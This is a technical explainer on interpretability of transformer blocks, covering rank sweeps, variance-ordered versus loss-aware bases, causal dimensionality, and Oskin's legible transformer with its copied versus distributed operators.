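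The 95 percent level is a convention, and how much the choice of level affects the causal rank depends on the shape of the curve. In arrangement A, every level above 75 percent gives a causal rank of 4. But if one operator accounts for 94 percent of a block's damage and 50 small ones share the remaining 6 percent equally, the causal rank is 1 at the 90 percent level, 10 at 95 percent and 43 at 99 percent. Wang and colleagues use the 99 percent level. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, reaching it took 39.1 percent of the dimensions for the attention output, or about 1,600, and 95.3 percent for the feed-forward output, or about 3,900. A lower level would give smaller numbers, so two causal ranks are comparable only at the same level, and publishing the whole curve is safer than publishing one number.

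Random bases serve as a control. On average, *r* random directions in a *d*-dimensional stream capture *r*/*d* of a vector's squared length, so four random directions in 768 dimensions would restore about 0.5 percent of arrangement A in the quadratic model, compared with 100 percent for the fitted ones. This control is easy to beat because a random direction captures so little of what the network writes. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), learned directions carried 1.6 to 4.8 percent of the variance in five sets of representations, while the average over 500 random directions was between 0.05 and 0.26 percent. A stricter control uses the largest *r* directions of another block of the same size in the same layer, since the model does write along those. If they restore nearly as much, the fitted basis reflects something common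 to the layer rather than the operators of this block.

### A large direction that does nothing

The singular value decomposition minimises the squared error, but the loss may respond very differently to errors in different directions.

Suppose a block writes along two perpendicular directions. The average squared size of its output is 9 along the first and 1 along the second. Later layers don't use the first direction, while errors along the second add 0.1 nats to the loss per unit of squared size. Removing the block then raises the loss by 9 × 0 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 nats.

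| Directions added back | Share of the squared size | Restored fraction |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 90% | 0% |
| Second only | 10% | 100% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

The decomposition puts the large inert direction ahead of the useful one, so the sweep restores nothing at rank 1 and everything at rank 2. This gives a causal rank of 2, although one direction would be enough. With ten large inert directions ahead of the useful one, the result would be 11. A sweep in order of variance therefore gives an upper bound. If it reaches 95 percent at rank *r*, then *r* directions are enough, but a better choice of directions might need fewer. Oskin's deep layers contain a dominant direction of this kind.

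Salfati shows that the share of variance a projection keeps can be a poor predictor of the loss. In the middle layers of GPT-2, 8 of the 768 directions hold about 95 percent of the residual stream's variance, but projecting the stream onto them in layers 3 to 8 raised the perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 directions, which hold 99.9 percent of the variance, still raised it to 145, a loss 1.1 nats higher than the intact model's. This projection removes more than a rank sweep on one block does, because it also removes everything that earlier layers wrote outside the chosen directions.

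Salfati explains the result with the formula importance = variance × sensitivity, where sensitivity is how strongly the output responds to a small change along a direction. The formula fits the two-direction example, but it fits the GPT-2 result less easily, because Salfati also found that sensitivity, averaged over tokens, was about the same in every direction. Importance should then follow variance, and the 8 directions with the most variance should have preserved most of the performance. One likely reason they didn't is that averages hide differences between tokens. Delisle and Tan found 97 percent of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer along one direction, which they trace to massive activations. If a few tokens supply most of that variance, the highest-variance directions reproduce those tokens well and the others poorly, but the loss weights every token equally.

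A high share of explained variance can hide a poor reconstruction for the same reason. The autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the variance overall, yet left a third of the variance outside the largest direction unexplained. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) reports that in one GPT-2 feed-forward block, a linear function of the input predicts 99.6 percent of the variance in the output, and a rank-1 version does nearly as well. But the linear function predicts only 16 percent of the variance for the median output dimension, so the rank-1 result describes little beyond one very large direction.

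The directions of high variance can also be the ones to which the output is sensitive. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) argues that training tends to align the two, since later layers learn only from activations that earlier layers produce. In a small image classifier, the directions to which the output was sensitive came to align with those of high variance during training. But even when the two sets of directions match, their order by variance can differ from their order by sensitivity. In the two-direction example, the block uses the useful direction, but that direction ranks last by variance.

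### Choosing directions by their effect on the output

The easiest remedy is to keep the directions from the decomposition but reorder them. One can remove the directions one at a time from the full reconstruction, measure the loss on a second sample of text, and rank them by how much their removal raises it. *Beyond Components* (2025) does something similar with singular directions of a model's weights. It trains a mask with one number per direction, and directions that do not help to separate masculine from feminine contexts get values close to zero. Reordering does not rotate the directions, though, so if the useful one lies halfway between two of the decomposition's directions, the sweep still needs both.

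A second approach stretches the stream before the decomposition. Let *e* be the part of a contribution that a reconstruction leaves out, written as a row, and let the matrix *H* describe how strongly the loss responds to each direction, so that the damage is the average of *e·H·e*ᵀ. If *G* is a matrix with *G·G*ᵀ = *H*, the damage equals the average squared length of *e·G*. The method therefore multiplies the centred *C* by *G*, applies the singular value decomposition to the result, keeps *r* pieces and undoes the stretching. In the two-direction example, *G* multiplies the inert direction by zero, so the stretched matrix has rank 1 and the sweep finds the useful direction with its first piece.

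*LSVD* (2026) applies this idea to compressing the weights of vision-language models. It minimises an estimate of the increase in the loss, based on the loss's curvature. An ordinary decomposition minimises the error in the weights instead, and activation-aware methods minimise the error in a layer's output.

Building *H* requires knowing how the output responds to small changes in the stream. The Jacobian *J* at a token is a table of slopes that describe this response, with one row per output and one column per dimension of the stream. The average of *J*ᵀ*J* over many inputs gives every direction's average squared effect on the outputs, and its eigenvectors can be ranked by this effect. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) computes this average over 8,000 particle-physics events and keeps only directions that reappear in a separate part of the data.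 *Shaped SAEs* (2026) averages the Jacobian itself first and then decomposes it, calling the directions with a strong effect "live" and the others "quiet". With this method, a direction that raises an output on half of the tokens and lowers it equally on the rest looks quiet because its average slope is zero, although its average squared effect is large.

Sensitivity alone is no better than variance alone, because a block may never write along the directions the output is most sensitive to. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) combines the two. The method first centres the activations, drops directions with almost no variance and rescales the others to equal variance. It then decomposes the Jacobian between one layer and the next, and drops the directions that have no influence. On a network trained for modular arithmetic and on an image classifier, the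 resulting basis isolated relevant features better than a basis chosen by variance. On GPT-2 small and another small language model, it brought little improvement.

That result is a reason to test a loss-aware basis instead of trusting it. The slopes describe the effect of small changes, and removing a block may be a large one. The researcher can run the same sweep with each basis and compare the causal ranks. Each rank is an upper bound, so the lowest is the most informative, provided that the final measurement uses text not used to fit or select the directions.

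### Causal dimensionality

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, use the Jacobian to count directions without removing anything. They define the causal dimensionality κ of a layer as

κ = effective rank of the average of *J*ᵀ*J*

Here *J* contains the derivatives of all the logits with respect to the residual stream at that layer, and the effective rank uses the eigenvalues of the averaged matrix in place of singular values. If the logits respond equally to four directions and not at all to the others, κ is 4. The definition also counts directions that raise every logit by the same amount, even though this leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

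Computing the matrix exactly would take thousands of runs per input, so Sarkar and Deka estimate κ indirectly, in four steps:

1. Take seven sparse autoencoders for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, with between 16,384 and 1,048,576 features.
2. Estimate each feature's effect on the output by multiplying its activation by the slope of the output.
3. Set a threshold that 2 percent of the features in the smallest autoencoder pass, and count the features above it in every autoencoder.
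4. Fit a curve that levels off as the autoencoders get wider. The level it approaches is the estimate of κ.

The number of features that are ever active grew 15.6-fold from the narrowest autoencoder to the widest, while the number above the threshold grew only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427. The fitted curve levels off at about 1,990, or 86 percent of the layer's 2,304 dimensions, so the output would respond to most of the stream on ordinary text.

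The estimate is much less certain than the growth figures. Sarkar and Deka fitted a two-parameter curve to four points. Resampling those points gives an interval from 545 to 5,130, and the upper end is more than twice the largest possible κ. The participation ratio, another summary of the same scores, gives about 280. The slow growth also depends on the threshold. At a tenth of the original threshold, the count grew 21-fold. Gemma-2-9B and the smaller model have the same count of 328 because the method takes 2 percent of 16,384 in both.

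The more serious problem for choosing a basis is that the method does not find the causal directions. Sarkar and Deka built a toy model with 50 known causal directions in a 64-dimensional space, and none of their 24 autoencoders recovered any of them. The estimated effects also correlated much better with the effects of patching in activations from another input (0.84) than with those of setting features to zero (0.36) or to their mean (0.19). A rank sweep relies on zero and mean replacement.

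Even an exact κ would differ from a causal rank, because κ measures how many directions in the whole stream the later layers respond to, whichever component wrote them. A block made of copies may write along only 4 of 1,990 such directions, which would give it a causal rank of 4.

### A task with a known minimum rank

Nobody knows the correct rank for a block in a language model in advance. Larson (2026), in *The Rank the Task Demands*, used a task for which the minimum rank can be predicted from algebra. The task uses groups, which are sets of operations where performing any two in succession is equivalent to performing a single operation in the set. The 24 rotations of a cube are an example. The model reads a sequence of up to eight operations and must produce a matrix representing their combined effect. The predicted minimum rank is the smallest matrix size that can represent each operation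 in the group with a different matrix.

Larson trained small transformers whose output matrix had two spare dimensions, and cut that matrix to a chosen rank throughout training. The score is the share of new sequences on which the output had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the correct matrix. The table gives averages over four training runs.

| Group | Predicted minimum | Score one rank below | Score at the minimum | Score without a limit |
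|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 symmetries of a triangle | 2 | 0% | 56% | 64% |
| 24 rotations of a cube | 3 | 0% | 69% | 63% |
| 60 rotations of an icosahedron | 3 | 0% | 65% | 63% |
| 120 permutations of five objects | 4 | 0% | 70% | 68% |
| 360 even permutations of six objects | 5 | 0% | 68% | 65% |

Larson points out that geometry guarantees the zeros, so they are weaker evidence than they look. The correct matrix has equal singular values in all *d* of its dimensions, so a matrix of rank *k* can reach a cosine similarity of at most √(*k*/*d*) with it. One rank below the minimum, this ceiling runs from 0.71 for the triangle to 0.89 for the largest group. The score ignores everything below 0.9, so training could not have raised any score above zero. The square of the ceiling is *k*/*d*, which for rank 3 out of 4 is the same 75 percent as in arrangement A. The gradual rise looks like a sudden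 jump only because of the 0.9 cutoff. A causal rank reported without the curve has the same weakness.

Models limited to the minimum rank did about as well as models without a limit, which was not guaranteed. The evidence is weakest for the triangle, where only two of the four runs came within 10 percent of their unlimited counterparts. Larson limited the rank during training, so the models could adapt to the limit. A rank sweep reduces the rank of a network trained without a limit, so the unlimited models are the closer comparison. Their output matrices had effective ranks of 1.8 to 4.7 for predicted minimums of 2 to 5, so they barely used the two spare dimensions.

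Larson's first attempt also shows how a constant part can distort a rank measurement. The correct matrices in that version included a two-dimensional block that was the same for every sequence. Models with a limited rank learned this block first because it was the easiest way to reduce the error, which left two fewer ranks for the task itself. They failed at the predicted minimum rank until Larson replaced the block with zeros.

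## What the rank sweep found in one trained transformer

In July 2026, Oskin ran a rank sweep on the legible transformer, a model in which removing one unit has almost no effect but removing every unit of the same kind raises the loss by 0.65 nats. Oskin found that the first layer computes a few operators and repeats each across many units, while layers near the end compute many operators that each need several units working together. This evidence comes from a single training run of a small and unusual model.

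### A model built from logical operations

The model has 125 million parameters, 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Oskin trained it on one pass through a large collection of web text. Each feed-forward layer contains 1,536 pairs of detectors. For a stream vector *x*, the detectors in a pair compute

*A* = σ(*a*·*x*) and *B* = σ(*b*·*x*)

where *a* and *b* are learned read vectors and σ is a curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each pair drives two units. An intersection unit multiplies the detectors to give a fuzzy "*A* and *B*", and a set-difference unit computes "*A* and not *B*".

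| *A* | *B* | Intersection, *A*·*B* | Set difference, *A*·(1 − *B*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

An ordinary unit has one read vector and responds to the sum of the features it reads, so a strong match with one feature can have the same effect as weaker matches with two. An intersection unit can distinguish these cases because it multiplies the responses of two read vectors, *A* and *B*. Oskin showed this by writing new read vectors into one unit of layer 6, so that *A* detected contexts containing "king" and *B* detected contexts containing "France". The product reached 0.35 when both words were present and was 0 when either was missing.

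A single unit can therefore hold a whole conjunction. Since every unit has a stated operation, we can pose the question about copies and distributed codes simply, by asking whether each conjunction the trained network uses has its own unit.

Detectors do not become decisive without some pressure during training. Oskin's first penalty was the average of *v*(1 − *v*) for each detector value *v*, which is zero at 0 and 1 and largest at one half. Over many tokens, this average equals

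μ(1 − μ) − variance

where μ is the detector's mean. A detector that is 1 on half of the tokens and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it pays nothing. But a detector stuck at 1 pays nothing either, and with this penalty alone only 2 percent of the feed-forward detectors ended up both decisive and responsive to the input. Oskin added a second penalty for any detector whose variance falls below 0.003. A useful detector that is on for just 1 percent of tokens has a variance of about 0.0099 and escapes it.

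In a June 2026 model with the same kind of unit, Oskin found that training broke down when logical units made up three quarters or more of each feed-forward layer. In the July model, every unit instead blends its logical operation with an ordinary activation, in proportions set by training. The logical share averages 0.81 and never falls below about 0.20. With the blend and both penalties, 78 percent of the detectors became decisive and responsive.

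### Few operators at the start, many near the end

The 0.65 nats came from removing the intersection units of all 12 layers together. For the rank sweep, Oskin worked on one layer's 1,536 intersection units at a time. The layers are numbered from 0.

| | Layer 0 | Layers 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank that restores 95 percent of the block's effect | 4 | about 256 |
| Units involved in each operator | about 180 | 15 to 40 |
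| Single-unit match | above 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.7 |

Between these extremes, the causal rank rises steadily with depth. Oskin also reports a redundancy factor, which falls from 183 to 14.

The two measurements at layer 0 support each other. A low rank alone would also fit block C from the earlier example, but the best single-unit match in that block was only 0.49. A correlation of 0.9 means one unit accounts for 81 percent of the variance in an operator's signal, so each main operator at layer 0 has at least one unit that nearly reproduces it.

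It is less certain that the other units are equally good. The single-unit match is a maximum, so one excellent unit and 179 weak ones would give the same figure. Removing single units did no damage, which counts against this, since losing the one excellent unit should hurt. Counting the units that exceed 0.9 for each operator would give more direct evidence of copying. The figures also leave about half the layer unexplained, because four operators with 180 units each account for only 720 of its 1,536 units.

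The number of operators may be small because layer 0 receives little information besides the current token. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) built closely related models in which attention heads also pass on values between 0 and 1. The early heads in those models mostly moved values that hardly changed with the input. If the July model behaves similarly, its first feed-forward layer receives little information about the surrounding words.

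At layers 9 and 10, the best unit accounts for only 16 to 49 percent of an operator's variance, and the rank is a third of the stream's full width. If all 256 directions are operators with 15 to 40 units each, they would need 3,840 to 10,240 units without sharing, but the layer has only 1,536 intersection units. Each unit would then serve between two and seven operators on average, and this kind of sharing gives a distributed code a high rank.

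A unit's output blends logical and ordinary activations, which complicates this interpretation. Removing the output removes both parts, so the reconstruction has to replace both. Some of the 256 directions may therefore come from the ordinary part and have nothing to do with conjunctions. Oskin does not report separate sweeps for the two parts.

### The largest signal is almost useless

At every layer, a single pattern accounts for 74 to 90 percent of the variance in the block's activations, and one unit reproduces that pattern perfectly. But at layer 10, adding back a rank-1 reconstruction restores only 3.7 percent of the lost performance, so nearly all of the block's contribution to performance comes from the remaining variance.

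This affects how researchers look for important units and count operators. In his first attempts to interpret the units, Oskin ranked them by activation strength and found only the pattern with the strongest activations. Someone who counted directions by variance could conclude that the block at layer 10 does essentially one thing, even though restoring its effect takes about 256 directions.

The loud pattern adds only one direction to the causal rank. But if the sweep also took the other directions in order of variance, both causal ranks are upper bounds. The rank of 4 at layer 0 is low enough to show that the block needs few directions, but a better ordering might lower the rank of 256.

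### Token features and a clause-boundary operator

The sweep suggests that layer 10 distributes its operators, but some of its units detect a single feature well. Oskin labelled tokens by five surface features and compared the best intersection unit in that layer with the best linear combination of all such units. The score is again the probability that a token with the feature ranks above one without it.

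| Token feature | All units combined | Best unit alone | Lead of the best unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newline | 0.97 | 1.00 | +0.03 |
| Digit | 0.94 | 0.97 | +0.03 |
| Punctuation | 0.91 | 0.86 | −0.05 |
| First piece of a word | 0.87 | 0.81 | −0.06 |
| Capitalised word | 0.82 | 0.75 | −0.07 |

The best combination of the block's units can never do worse than one of those units alone, since it could ignore all the others. The fitted combination did worse on newlines and digits, so it was not the best one for unseen text. The combined scores therefore underestimate what the whole block could do, and on the last three features the single units may trail by more than the 5 to 7 points shown.

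Oskin contrasts these features with the operators the decomposition found in the deep layers. The clearest one responds to clause and sentence boundaries. It fires on *But*, *If* and *When*, and on the punctuation around reported speech. It involves 21 units, and no single unit reproduces it. Removing the operator has a small but real effect on the loss. The output of such operators does not favour any particular word in the vocabulary.

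Oskin concludes from this that the model keeps features of visible tokens in single units and spreads more abstract concepts across several units. This fits the examples, but Oskin identified the two groups in different ways. The five token features are categories a person chose in advance. The deep operators are directions from a matrix decomposition, which can mix several concepts, and a mixture may have no matching unit even if each concept in it does. A fairer comparison would label clause openings by hand, as Oskin did with digits, and test how well one unit detects them.

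### An earlier model with the same kind of unit

The June model supports part of the result for layer 0. Removing the first-layer unit that separates function words from content words hardly changed the loss, and neither did reversing the *B* detector.

Oskin then removed the feature instead of the unit, by deleting one direction from the layer's entire output. This did 148 times as much damage as deleting a random direction of equal length. For a second unit, which responds to sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. As one would expect, the damage from deleting the first direction was 1.6 times as great at function words, and the damage from deleting the second was 4.2 times as great at the relevant positions. The network evidently uses both features, even though it hardly depends on the units used to find them.

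These ratios show that other parts of the layer write along the same directions, but not that those parts are copies. In the eight-unit example from the first section, the distributed code also writes along a single vector, and deleting that vector removes the whole operator whether the units are redundant copies or a distributed code. A random direction is also a weak control. The July sweep adds the single-unit match that the June experiment lacked.

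Other measurements from June show that layer 0 was special in that model too. Its average product *A*·*B* was 0.134, compared with 0.013 to 0.040 in the deeper layers that Oskin lists. In those layers, the average *B* was close to 0.5. If a unit's *B* stays at 0.5, it only halves *A*, so the unit is a single detector rather than a conjunction. The July model's minimum-variance penalty discourages a constant *B*, so its deep units may work differently.

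The size of the damage also differs greatly between the two models. Removing the logical units in layer 0 alone raised the loss by 2.23 nats in June, more than three times the cost of removing every intersection unit in July. One likely reason is that the July experiment left the set-difference units in place. The two units in a pair share their detectors, and their activations add up to *A*:

*A*·*B* + *A*·(1 − *B*) = *A*

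After the intersection unit is removed, the other unit still provides some information about both detectors. The 0.65 nats therefore measures only what the rest of the network cannot do without the intersections, which may be much less than the detectors' total contribution.

### Training the model to avoid correlated units

If the network contains many copies, penalising correlation during training should reduce them. Oskin tested this by adding a term to the loss:

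penalty = λ × average of *R*ᵢⱼ² over all pairs of different detectors

*R* is the correlation between two detectors' values across the tokens in a batch, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows four of the six settings. A concept's readers are the later units that take input along its direction. Inputs per unit is the number of tokens, earlier concepts and attention directions needed to reconstruct what a unit reads.

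| λ | Average size of correlation | Readers per concept | Inputs per unit | Decisive, responsive detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 20.8 | 2.2 | 79% |
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 71% |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.016 | 1.4 | 14.9 | 62% |

The penalty did not reduce the model's quality. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 23.2 percent without it and 23.9 percent at the strongest setting. Some duplication was therefore unnecessary for performance at this scale. Oskin suggests, however, that shared concepts might help a model handle unfamiliar combinations, an ability these tests do not measure.

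The largest practical difference was in editing. Oskin edited a unit by adding a multiple of a word's embedding to its write vector, so that the unit promoted that word whenever it fired. Side effects are changes in the model's predictions at tokens where the unit does not fire, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Without the penalty, changing a concept required editing a group of units that fire together (median size 562), and the side effects grew from 0.002 to 0.014 as the edits became stronger. At the strongest penalty, Oskin could edit a single unit instead, and the side effects stayed near 0.0001.

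Oskin describes the concept in the second model as occupying a single unit, but also says that the penalty spreads each concept wider and leaves open how a concept could be made more compact. These descriptions are compatible if the first refers to the unit's output, where one unit replaces a large group that fired together, and the second refers to its input, where that unit combines about 15 sources instead of two. But this does not establish whether an operator that once needed 21 units, such as the one for clause boundaries, now needs only one.

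Low correlation cannot establish it either. The two units in the earlier example, which carry *p* + *q* and *p* − *q*, are uncorrelated and would incur no penalty, but recovering *p* requires both. The penalty discourages copies but has no direct effect on this kind of distributed code.

Oskin does not report a rank sweep on the penalised model, which would help show what the penalty did. If the penalty only removed copies, the number of units per operator at layer 0 should fall from 180 towards one, while the single-unit match at layers 9 and 10 should stay between 0.4 and 0.7. If it also gave distributed operators their own units, the match at layers 9 and 10 should rise towards 1.

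The figure of 562 is also hard to reconcile with the sweep. It is three times the largest redundancy factor, and most of the units suitable for editing lie in the deeper layers, where the factor is much lower. Units that fire together need not be copies. The pattern that dominates every layer could make hundreds of units fire together even if their weaker, useful signals differ, so some of the 562 may be in the group only because they share that pattern.

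### One training run and an incomplete method

Oskin used one random seed for every model in the July paper. This matters because when Oskin trained eight ordinary models of the same size in September, which differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data, three failed to reach normal quality. The failed models looked more legible than the successful ones because the inputs to their units were easier to identify from the weights. They also used far fewer dimensions in their early layers, 30 to 46 as measured by the participation ratio, compared with 98 to 107 in the successful models.

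A partial collapse of this kind could lower the causal rank of an early block without any useful copying. The July model scored 23.2 percent on LAMBADA, between the failed models (15.2 to 21.4 percent) and the five successful ones (24.8 to 27.4 percent). Oskin treats the July model as equal in quality to a conventional one. Its lower score may simply reflect its different architecture, but the participation ratio of its early layers would be worth checking.

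The result could hold across seeds even if each seed produced different directions. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) compared two ordinary models trained from different seeds and found that they represented concepts in frames about 90 degrees apart, no closer than chance. A replication should therefore compare causal ranks and single-unit matches, and not expect the operators to line up.

Oskin also does not say whether the reconstruction subtracts the mean or whether the directions were fitted and tested on separate text. Fitting and testing on the same text would make the causal ranks too low. Both reported ranks are powers of two, which suggests that the sweep doubled the rank at each step. If so, 128 was too few, and the rank reported as 256 could be anywhere between 129 and 256. These uncertainties are far too small to explain the gap between 4 and 256.

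The redundancy factor is harder to interpret because the paper does not define it. The reported values are 183 at layer 0 and 14 at a layer with a causal rank of 256, but dividing the number of units by the causal rank would give 384 and 6. The general decline with depth is probably safe to use, but the individual values are not.

Because each block has a small effect, the 95 percent threshold is sensitive to small errors. If the 12 layers shared the 0.65 nats equally, each would account for about 0.054, and the last 5 percent would be less than 0.003 nats. Oskin reports no margin of error for the restored fractions and no random control like the one used in June. The set-difference units in the same layer would be a natural comparison.

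The largest gap is that the sweep has not been run on a conventional transformer, and there seems to be no independent replication. Oskin argues that ordinary networks probably arrange their concepts in a similar way and points out that the measurements apply to them unchanged. But the training method itself may encourage copies. The minimum-variance penalty requires every detector to respond to something, whereas an ordinary unit that serves no purpose can stay inactive. The easiest way for such a detector to satisfy the penalty may be to follow a signal that other detectors already follow.

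Ordinary models show one similar trend. In the five successful models of Oskin's August study, the participation ratio of the residual stream fell to about ten in the middle layers and rose to 70 or more at the output. The ratio measures the variance of the whole stream, not what any block contributes to the loss, so it gives little evidence about redundant copies. But it suggests that conventional models might also need more directions near the output than in the middle, which a rank sweep could test directly.

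## When rank alone gives the wrong answer

As block C showed, a low rank does not establish that the units are copies, because the rank does not determine how they divide the work. Khemais distinguishes the number of components from the rank. A computation carried by *k* components may span only *r* dimensions, and *r* is smaller than *k* whenever the components' write vectors are linearly dependent.

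The single-unit match supplies the missing information. Projecting the block's contribution onto an operator's direction gives one number per token, and the match is the highest correlation, ignoring sign, between that signal and any single unit's activation. The researcher should pick the best unit on one sample of text and measure its correlation on another, because with 1,536 units and 1,000 independent tokens, chance alone would produce a match of about 0.11.

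| Causal rank | Single-unit match | Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Copies | Block A, with 25 copies of each of four operators |
| High | Low | A distributed code that many operators share | 100 signals, each spread over 100 units |
| Low | Low | Different units that jointly build one quantity | Ten units that add up to *x*² |
| High | High | Single-purpose units | 100 units with one signal each |

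Both arrangements with a low match are distributed codes by the definition used so far. A low rank with a high match could also come from one working unit among 99 idle ones, in which case removing that unit would cause all the damage.

### Ten units that add up to a square

Suppose that *x* is a feature of the input, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and that a block has to write *x*² along a vector *v*. Its units have the form max(0, *x* − *t*), which is zero up to a threshold *t* and then rises in a straight line. Each unit has a mirror image, max(0, −*x* − *t*), that responds to negative values. Together they can build the square, because

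*x*² = 2 ∫₀¹ [max(0, *x* − *t*) + max(0, −*x* − *t*)] d*t*

Five evenly spaced thresholds already approximate the integral well. In the table, each of the ten units has the write vector 0.4*v*.

| *x* | *t* = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Mirror images, summed | Block writes | *x*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.00*v* | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36*v* | 0.36 |
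| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24*v* | 0.25 |
| −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.36*v* | 0.36 |

The block is never off by more than 0.01. Everything it writes lies along *v*, so its rank is 1, the same as for ten copies. But for thresholds between 0 and 1, the correlation of one unit with *x*² is

(1 − *t*²)²/24 ÷ √[4/45 · ((1 − *t*)³/6 − (1 − *t*)⁴/16)]

This is 0.43 at *t* = 0, peaks at about 0.6 near *t* = 0.55, and falls to 0.40 at *t* = 0.9. No unit can do better because each one is silent on at least half of the range.

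The keep-few test directly measures how many units the operator needs, which a low match does not show. In the quadratic model, the best single unit repairs about 37 percent of the damage from removing this block. The unit with *t* = 0.3 and its mirror image, both rescaled, together repair 99 percent.

Training can produce the same arrangement. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers *a* and *b* and returns the remainder after division by 59. Its feed-forward layer has 512 units, and its job is to double frequencies. For a few values of *k*, it receives waves in *k*(*a* + *b*)/2 and produces waves in *k*(*a* + *b*). Most units serve mainly one value of *k*. Apart from a factor that the whole group shares, unit *i* computes max(0, cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φᵢ)) and changes the score of each possible answer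 *c* in proportion to cos(*kc* + 2φᵢ). The phases φᵢ lie roughly evenly around the circle, so the sum over the group approximates

∫ max(0, cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)) · cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

which is largest at the correct answer. Each unit supplies one rectangle under the curve of the integral. Yip and colleagues checked that this account generalises to another 150 transformers.

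A group of this kind writes a cosine and a sine, so its rank is 2 however many units it has. With the shared factor held fixed, the formula implies a correlation of about 0.39 between one unit's activation and the wave it helps to build. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the phases need not be evenly spaced in a similar two-layer network. With random phases, the probability of a correct answer tends to 1 as the layer gets wider. In such a wide layer, any one unit can be removed as safely as a redundant copy, even though no unit computes the wave alone.

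### One block, two lists of signals

High-rank arrangements are harder to tell apart. Suppose there are 100 uncorrelated signals *s*₁ to *s*₁₀₀, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Unit *i* carries *s*ᵢ and writes it along its own direction *e*ᵢ. The directions are all perpendicular to each other and equally important to the loss. This is arrangement B with one job per unit.

Now rotate the signals across the units. Let *R* be a 100-by-100 table whose rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and give unit *j* the activation and write vector

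*a*ⱼ = Σᵢ *R*ⱼᵢ*s*ᵢ and *c*ⱼ = Σᵢ *R*ⱼᵢ*e*ᵢ

The columns of *R* are then perpendicular too, so the cross terms cancel and Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*c*ⱼ = Σᵢ *s*ᵢ*e*ᵢ, so the block's output is unchanged. If every entry of *R* is 0.1 or −0.1, each signal is spread equally over all 100 units.

| Measurement | One signal per unit | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of removing the block | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cost of removing any one unit | 0.01 | 0.01 |
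| Cost of removing any 50 units | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Causal rank at 95 percent | 95 | 95 |
| Match with the signals *s* | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Match with the signals *a* | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The last two rows differ only in the list of signals. The rotated block counts as distributed if we start from *s*, and the original block does if we start from *a*. Whether a block is distributed therefore depends on the choice of signals, and none of the removals in the table gives a reason to prefer either list.

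Real units apply a nonlinear function to their input, which gives some reason to prefer one set of axes over a rotated one. A unit that computes max(0, *x*) is never negative, and the detectors in Oskin's legible model stay between 0 and 1. Many rotations of these activations would include values that the units cannot produce.

### Who chooses the signals

A person can choose them, as Oskin did by labelling digits and newlines. The labels have a clear meaning but cover only what that person thought to look for.

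A matrix decomposition covers everything the block writes but imposes conditions. The singular value decomposition requires perpendicular directions and uncorrelated signals. If several singular values are equal, any rotation of their directions also meets these conditions, and the software returns an arbitrary one. For the block with one signal per unit, it could return signals that each mix many units, and the match would be low even though each unit has a separate function. An even mixture of *m* single-purpose units has a match of 1/√*m*, which is 0.71 for two units and 0.41 for six. The matches of 0.4 to 0.7 that Oskin found in deep layers fall in this range, although an even mixture of 15 units, the fewest Oskin reports per operator there, would give only 0.26.

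Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, compared two decompositions on a case with a known answer. They built 28 artificial edge detectors that differed in frequency, angle and phase, then tried to recover those attributes from the activations. Principal component analysis, which is the singular value decomposition of centred data, found frequency and phase but missed angle. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent signals and allows directions that are not perpendicular, found all three. In the first layer of a trained image classifier, it found all seven attributes the researchers expected, while principal component analysis found five. People judged these results by looking at generated images with the expected attributes in mind, so the comparison is only suggestive. Independent component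 analysis cannot separate signals with a normal distribution, because rotating them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

Another option is to use the signals that later units read, which can be found from their read vectors. This ties the choice to the network's computation, but different units may read different mixtures, so it may not produce a single list. A low match under several of these choices is better evidence of a distributed code than a low match with the output of one decomposition.

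### Replacing the block with one unit per operator

Copies are easier to establish, because comparing two units' activations requires no list of signals. The most direct test removes the whole block and lets one unit stand in for each operator:

1. On one sample of text, sort the units into as many groups as the causal rank, so that the units in a group correlate strongly with one another.
2. Choose one representative per group, and fit a straight line that predicts every other unit's activation from it.
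3. On held-out text, compute only the representatives. Multiply each missing unit's write vector by the slope of its line, add the result to the representative's write vector, and add the lines' constant terms to the output.
4. Measure the restored fraction.

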